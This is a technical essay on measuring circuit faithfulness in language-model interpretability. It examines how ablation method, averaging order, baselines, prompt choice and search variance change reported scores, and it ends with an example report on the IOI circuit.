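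4. Compute both scores again and check whether the circuit with the higher original agreement rate now comes first.

The two members of each of the 100 pairs differed by at least 0.5 points in agreement and were misranked on both sets of prompts. Half of the pairs came from resampling, and a quarter each from mean and zero ablation. Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 random choices of components for each pair, starting with 80% of the available components and going down to 5%. They counted a pair as repaired if the same choice corrected the order on both sets of prompts.

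They repaired 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the components was enough. This typically meant restoring the inputs to a single component, over 17 connections. A score can therefore depend heavily on a small part of the model outside the circuit. The resampling cases also support the earlier concern about combining activations from different prompts.

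The 96% figure is less conclusive than it looks, because many changes were tried on each pair. If each change to the signals had a 10% chance of reversing the order by accident, 50 independent attempts would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9^50) of producing at least one reversal. The real attempts were not independent, since later choices often came from within an earlier successful one, but the problem remains. Checking the repair on other prompts doesn't remove it, because a change that reverses the order on one set of prompts will often do so on a similar set.

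Geng and colleagues say that they ran no matched random controls. A useful control would apply the same search to pairs that the score already ranks correctly. If restoring the original signals reversed those rankings just as often, the experiment would show that rankings are fragile, not that the original signals correct them.

The experiment also doesn't resolve the problem with the reference ranking. For the mean and zero cases, a repair shows that the score depended on the replaced signals, but this would also be true if the methods merely disagreed. For the resampling cases, the researchers also measured agreement in a distorted context, and they treated that original order as the right answer throughout. The repairs support the idea that a circuit's surroundings influence the ranking, but they don't show which circuit is closer to the undisturbed model. Geng and colleagues present the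 restoration as a diagnosis rather than a better score, since the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute itself.

### A finding that held under the mean

Comparisons between circuits can change with the ablation method, but some broader conclusions are less sensitive to it. For example, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* builds circuits for six tasks in five language models, once from whole attention heads and MLPs and once from single neurons. It examines whether a task's circuit contains the same parts from one prompt to the next, and whether it is specific to that task.

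Circuits of heads and MLPs were consistent across prompts but not specific to their tasks. With one search method, EAP-IG, parts that recurred in at least half of the prompts made up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit, but ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but recurring neurons made up only 3.9% of a typical prompt's circuit.

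The researchers report that these conclusions from zero ablation still held under mean ablation. The study's design helps explain why. Consistency is a count of shared parts, so the replacement value used in the later test can't affect it. To measure specificity, they ablated only the circuit, which disturbs the model much less than ablating everything outside it. They also compared two ablations of the same kind, so any general loss of performance from zero ablation would affect both. Conditional co-ablation also left most of the model intact, and its ranking of backup heads barely changed with the replacement value.

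The search method strongly affected which parts ended up in a circuit. Switching from EAP-IG to relevance patching, another gradient-based method, raised the specificity gap from 0.7 to 5.4 points. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Repeating the final test with mean ablation checks whether the damage estimates are robust, but not whether the circuits are the right ones.

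### Circuits trained for one kind of replacement

*Circuit Condensation* shows a sharper dependence on the ablation method. Under mean ablation, its docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B fell to 0.00, while the one in Llama-3.2-1B kept 0.92. The number of edges doesn't explain this difference, since the median circuit had 3 edges in Gemma-3-1B, 697 in Llama-3.2-3B and 519 in Llama-3.2-1B.

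The training is a likely cause. Each round closes some edges by feeding them activations from a corrupted prompt, then trains a small set of added weights until the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original. The added weights learn to work with those replacements, and the circuit is never trained with mean activations. This resembles context distortion, except that here the circuit is optimised for the altered context, not just selected in it.

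The paper's main result is that, at similar accuracy, the condensed circuits were smaller than the best circuits from the unchanged models in 30 of 32 settings, by a factor of 8.1 on average. That result holds under resampling. The failures under mean ablation don't reverse it, because circuits from the unchanged models were also fragile when they left out a similar share of edges. But the result can't be assumed to hold under mean ablation, since a circuit that scores 0.00 has no useful accuracy to match.

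For IOI in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which Wang and colleagues had already assigned a role. A circuit of similar accuracy from the unchanged model had 61 heads, 25 of which had known roles. Unlike a faithfulness score, the count of heads with known roles doesn't depend on how a test fills in the complement, although resampling guided the search for both circuits.

### A shared core that fails under the mean

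*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studies a copying task in which the model reads five random words, a target word, ten more words and the first five again, then has to produce the target. The researchers varied how common the words were in the training data and used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

The circuits for common and rare words contained different edges but seemed to do the same thing. Under resampling, a core of edges shared across most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The core's performance fell sharply under mean ablation in the models with 410 million parameters or more. Whether the core is enough therefore depends on the ablation method, at least in the larger models.

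The choice of donor prompt may explain this result. The corrupted prompts change only the five repeated words near the end, so resampling preserves the original sequence and the target at every earlier position. A mean over many prompts would blur all of these words. A core that works under resampling may therefore supply only the part of the mechanism that detects the repetition, and depend on the rest of the model to represent the words it copies.

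The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges also mattered here. Keeping all the outgoing edges of each node in a circuit, rather than only the edges ACDC had selected, raised the circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The extra edges would have hidden the finding that structurally different circuits work interchangeably.

### Significant under one method only

The same paper reports an advantage for comparisons within a frequency band over comparisons between bands. Under resampling, the p-value was at most 0.028 in every model. Under mean ablation it ranged from 0.0938 to 0.211, and under zero ablation the advantage disappeared. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, the effect is significant under resampling but not under mean ablation, though this may not mean that the two methods disagree.

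That doesn't follow. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may be just as compatible with the effect found by the other method. Suppose the advantage is 0.020 under resampling and 0.012 under the mean, each with a standard error of 0.008:

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage under resampling | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
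| Advantage under the mean | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.13 |
| Difference between them | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.48 |

Only the first advantage is significant, but the difference between the two is well within what chance would produce. The standard error in the last row assumes that the two estimates are independent. If both come from the same circuits, a researcher should instead calculate the difference for each circuit and test whether the mean difference is zero. Two advantages could also both be significant even though the methods clearly disagree about the size, as with 0.100 under one method and 0.020 under the other.

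The p-values under mean ablation are therefore weaker evidence for the advantage, not evidence against it. The result under zero ablation also needs careful interpretation, because if zero ablation destroys the behaviour in every circuit, all the accuracies end up near the floor and no advantage can appear, even if one would under a milder ablation. The shared core's collapse from nearly full performance, however, is too large to depend on the 0.05 significance threshold.

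## What to report with a faithfulness score

The 87% for the IOI circuit is the ratio of two average margins. In another paper, "87% faithful" could mean the share of correct answers, a margin after subtracting a baseline, or an average of percentages from individual prompts. Wang and colleagues defined faithfulness as the absolute gap between the two average margins, which was 0.46. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) gives the circuit's published score as 0.2 and adds that the score's significance is unclear without a reference point.

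Two researchers who make the same six choices about the ablation can still get different scores for the same circuit if they average differently, use different prompts, or compute the mean activations from different numbers of examples.

### The order of averaging

A researcher can average the margins and then divide, or divide on each prompt and then average the percentages:

ratio of averages = 100 × E[m(C)] / E[m(M)]

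average of ratios = 100 × E[m(C) / m(M)]

Here E is the average over prompts. Two invented prompts show how far apart the results can be:

| | Full model's margin | Circuit's margin | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Prompt B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 600% |
| Ratio of averages | 3.05 | 2.8 | 92% |
| Average of ratios | | | 342% |

The circuit's margin differs from the full model's by 1 on prompt A and by only 0.5 on prompt B, but B dominates the average of ratios because the model's margin there is almost zero. If the model's and the circuit's margins on B were both 0.09 lower, the gap would still be 0.5, but B's percentage would be 5,100% and the average of ratios about 2,592%. The ratio of averages would stay at 92%, because it weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's margin, which gives B less than 2% of the weight.

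Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages. When Miller and colleagues switched to the average of ratios, the IOI circuit's scores were substantially higher. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defends the ratio of averages on the grounds that search methods such as EAP-IG average each edge's importance over all prompts, and so look for a circuit that reproduces the summed behaviour. Large percentage errors on prompts where the model barely shows the behaviour also have little effect on the ratio of averages.

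The ratio of averages can also become very large if the model's positive and negative margins nearly cancel. Suppose the model's margin is +1 on 51 prompts and −1 on 49, while the circuit's margin is always +1. The ratio of averages is 1/0.02, or 5,000%, and the average of ratios is 2%. A reader couldn't tell from either number that the circuit matches the model on about half of the prompts and reverses its preference on the rest. This could happen on IOI if a researcher always subtracted the second name's logit from the first's, whichever name was right.

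### Which prompts, and how many

Miller and colleagues also separated the IOI prompts by name order. The circuit scored consistently higher when the first name was repeated, as in "John and Mary … John", than when the second was. Two papers that mix the orders in different proportions would therefore report different scores.

The score also rises with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it is not entirely clear how many Wang and colleagues used. Miller and colleagues write in their paper that it was around seven per template, but in their post about the work they report needing only about four prompts to reproduce the 87%. These don't strictly conflict, since the first number describes the original procedure and the second a reproduction of its result.

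The post suggests that the numbers may be so small because the public code for IOI divides the requested number of prompts among the 15 templates. A request for 100 prompts would then provide only about seven per template. This explanation is a guess, because Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with different code. But a researcher who didn't know about the division could misreport the number of prompts by a factor of 15.

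### The spread between prompts

Even with every choice fixed, the IOI circuit's score varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They suspect that such a circuit scores well on average partly because very high and very low scores cancel out, and they recommend testing the worst case as well as the average.

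Wu and colleagues call this sample-wise variance and consider it largely harmless. They measure unfaithfulness, the distance of the normalised score from 1. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. Most circuits for one sentence template had low unfaithfulness, but one reached about 20, a normalised score of 21 or −19. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, while a larger one reached about 80.

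The extreme values came from prompts on which the full model's behaviour was weak, so the denominator was close to zero. The plain gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. Wu and colleagues also found a cause inside the model. When the behaviour is weak, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the minor edges contribute about the same, so a circuit with a fixed number of edges covers a smaller share of the total.

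A few prompts with margins near zero can produce outlying scores of 10,000%, but they can hardly widen the interquartile range. The concern that the IOI circuit often fails to match the model therefore remains. Researchers can separate the effect of small margins from real mismatches by reporting the gap in logits for each prompt as well as the percentage.

### Scores above 100%

A circuit that recovers 150% of the model's logit difference is as far from the model's value as one that recovers 50%. The circuit at 150% may perform the task better than the model, but researchers usually propose a circuit to explain what the model does.

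Averaging can hide a circuit's failures on individual prompts. If a circuit recovers 150% of the full model's margin on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, and that margin is the same on every prompt, the average is 100%. The average distance from 100% is 50 points, which describes the circuit much better.

### The fully ablated baseline

Normalised faithfulness subtracts the margin that remains when everything is ablated. Let p be the circuit's margin and b this baseline, both as fractions of the full model's margin. Then

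normalised score = (p − b) / (1 − b)

and the distance from a perfect score is

1 − normalised score = (1 − p) / (1 − b)

Subtracting the baseline thus divides the circuit's error by 1 − b. A negative baseline makes the error look smaller and a positive one makes it look larger:

| Baseline, as a share of the full margin | Circuit that recovers 87% | Circuit that recovers 150% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 200% |
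| 0% | 87% | 150% |
| −100% | 94% | 125% |

Donors with three unrelated names should give a baseline near 0%, since they favour neither answer. Donors with the opposite answer give a baseline near −100%, which halves each score's distance from 100%. An increase from 87% to 94% may therefore come entirely from a change of donor and formula. If researchers report the average margins of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model, readers can calculate either score.

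### A benchmark with one fixed test

*MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, makes scores comparable by fixing most of these choices. It always ablates by resampling and supplies one donor for each prompt. Its private test set for IOI contains names and objects that don't occur in the public data.

The benchmark grades search methods rather than single circuits. Each method has to find circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The benchmark's two measures are the circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between the curve and 1. The best CMD is 0.

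The table gives the CMD on IOI in two models. The last column shows how well each method ranks the edges of a known IOI circuit above other edges, in a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| How the method scores edges | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Ranking of known edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
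| EAP with resampling | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| EAP with means | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| EAP with fitted constants | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG with resampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Across the benchmark, searches that used resampling generally did best. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because those searches ran under nearly the same conditions as the test. In the one small model whose true circuit is known, EAP did slightly better with means or fitted constants than with resampling. One model is limited evidence, but the result suggests that part of resampling's advantage comes from searching and testing under similar conditions.

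The area also depends mostly on large circuits. At the benchmark's ten sizes, the circuit with 50% of the edges has a weight of 0.4 in the CMD and the one with 20% has 0.2, while the six circuits with 5% or less have a combined weight of about 0.07. A method could therefore score 0.03 if its circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 2% of the edges and were perfect at every larger size. Many circuits that researchers try to interpret are smaller than 2%. ACDC's circuit for year ranges had about 0.2% of the edges. Publishing the curve as well as the area would solve this problem.

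### Testing a circuit against chance

Shi and colleagues provide reference points for a score by turning the properties of a good circuit into statistical tests. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the researcher rejects if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. A circuit passes the first three tests below if the researcher does not reject the null hypothesis, and passes the last two if the researcher rejects it.

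| Test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The probability that the circuit outscores the full model on a random prompt is within 0.1 of one half |
| Independence | The complement's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score |
| Minimality | With probability above 0.9, removing a given edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge added at random |
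| Sufficiency | The probability that the circuit is more faithful than a random circuit is below 0.9 |
| Partial necessity | The probability that ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating a random circuit is at most 0.9 |

They applied the tests to six known circuits. The two Tracr circuits passed the first three tests, as they should. The circuits from trained models did less well:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
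|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year ranges | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The IOI circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. About a fifth of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the year circuit could be removed with little effect on faithfulness. The main results list the Docstring circuit as passing the minimality test, but according to an appendix, only the induction and Tracr circuits passed.

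All four circuits did better on the two easier tests. The IOI and year circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits with 30%. Beating the 90% circuits is weak evidence, because a random circuit that omits a tenth of the edges will usually omit some important ones. Ablating any of the four also did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits could come from the whole model, ablating the Docstring circuit no longer did clearly more damage.

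The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.01 below the model fails, while one that scores 5 too high on half of the prompts and 5 too low on the rest passes. The first three tests are also easier to pass with small samples, which provide less evidence against the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these tests miss a real fault.

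Testing minimality by removing one edge at a time also makes two edges that cancel each other look necessary, even though the circuit could do without the pair. Niels and Iván make this criticism of the original minimality criterion for the IOI circuit.

The ablation method also affects these tests. Shi and colleagues kept each circuit's original set-up, so they used zeros for the induction circuit and matched donors for the other three trained-model circuits. The induction circuit's better results are therefore not directly comparable with the others. On IOI and year ranges, ablating only the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when they used matched donors, but not when they used zeros.

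### Different circuits from repeated searches

A faithfulness score applies to the circuit from one search, and a second search may find a different one. Wu and colleagues distinguish two causes. Resampling variance arises when a researcher repeats the search on new prompts of the same kind, and it is unrelated to resample ablation. Rephrasing variance arises when the researcher words the task differently.

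To measure the first, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits by their overlap, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit. They also proposed a more stable search method, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies the average slope of the metric by the total change in an activation. CEAP instead multiplies the slope at each step by the change during that step:

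score = Σ slope(k) × (activation(k + 1) − activation(k))

Suppose an activation changes by 10 while the slope is 0, then stays constant while the slope is 1. EAP-IG gives it a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5, even though the change had no effect on the metric. CEAP gives it 0. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful.

Scoring each edge more accurately can't remove all the instability. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that an edge's importance varies between prompts even when researchers measure it by exact ablation. Researchers then average the importance over a limited number of prompts and apply a cut-off, so a small fluctuation can produce a different circuit. Overlap counts all edges equally, so the instability may be mostly among unimportant edges.

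Rephrasing the prompts had larger effects. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common. In transformers trained on code, including weight-sparse ones, the average overlap between the templates' circuits was 0.21 to 0.38 for closing quotation marks and 0.32 to 0.45 for telling "else" from "elif".

In one case, Wu and colleagues applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to "The teachers the parent". The first prompt needs a plural verb, and the second needs a singular verb to agree with "parent". On the second prompt, the full model gave singular verbs 12 percentage points more probability than plural ones, but with the first prompt's circuit it gave singular verbs 22 points less than plural ones.

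The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* says it is impossible to find a circuit that covers a whole task. The full paper says only that this may be challenging, which fits the evidence better. Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ, since the copying circuits for common and rare words had different edges but still worked interchangeably. The failed transfer between two prompts is more direct evidence of different mechanisms, but it is a single example, and the prompts also call for different verb forms. Either way, researchers should list their templates and give a score for each, because an average may not represent any of them.

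### One standard test or several

A fixed test such as the benchmark's lets researchers compare methods without reconciling their procedures. It also prevents them from trying several ablations and publishing the most flattering result. But a fixed test favours circuits found under its own conditions, and a circuit can pass it and still fail under others, as some condensed circuits did under mean ablation. A standard metric may also not work on every model. Wu and colleagues got infinite KL divergences from Pythia-160M because rounding turned some tiny probabilities into zeros.

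Reporting scores from several ablations shows how much the result depends on the ablation method, and it takes little compute compared with searching for the circuit. Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single GPU. But the scores can rank two circuits differently, and readers may pick whichever score suits them. Averaging the scores would not help, because the average would not measure anything in particular.

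The best compromise is to choose one main test before the search begins, based on the claim about the circuit, and to report the other tests separately as checks. The benchmark's test is a sensible main choice for comparing search methods. But if the claim is that a circuit produces a behaviour from scratch, a test that preserves the task's general setting is the wrong choice, even if it is standard.

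### A model report

The table shows what a full report on the IOI circuit could contain. The published entries describe the original test, including the number of prompts that Miller and colleagues say it used. The other entries are invented examples of what else readers would need.

| Item | Entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, at specified token positions | Published |
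| Task prompts | 15 templates, with names in both orders | Published |
| Test set | 1,000 prompts, none of them used in the search | Invented |
| Granularity | Attention heads, with MLPs running normally | Published |
| Component type | Nodes | Published |
| Replacement value | Mean over prompts with three unrelated names, separately for each template and position | Published |
| Prompts behind the mean | About seven per template | Published |
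| Token positions | Those the circuit specifies | Published |
| Direction and set | Clean run, complement ablated | Published |
| Metric | Logit of the right name minus logit of the repeated name | Published |
| Average margins | Full model 3.56, circuit 3.10 | Published |
| Margin with all heads ablated | 0.05 | Invented |
| Main score | 87%, as a ratio of averages | Published |
| Score after subtracting the baseline | 87% | Invented |
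| 95% confidence interval | 85% to 89% | Invented |
| Score by name order | 94% if the first name repeats, 80% if the second does | Invented |
| Circuit's margin minus the model's, by prompt | Middle half from −1.3 to 0.5, lowest twentieth below −2.8 | Invented |
| Checks with other replacement values | Resampling 78%, zero 31% | Invented |

An abstract is too short to include all these details, but it can give the essential ones in a single sentence: "With all other heads mean-ablated over three-name prompts, the circuit recovers 87% of the average logit difference."
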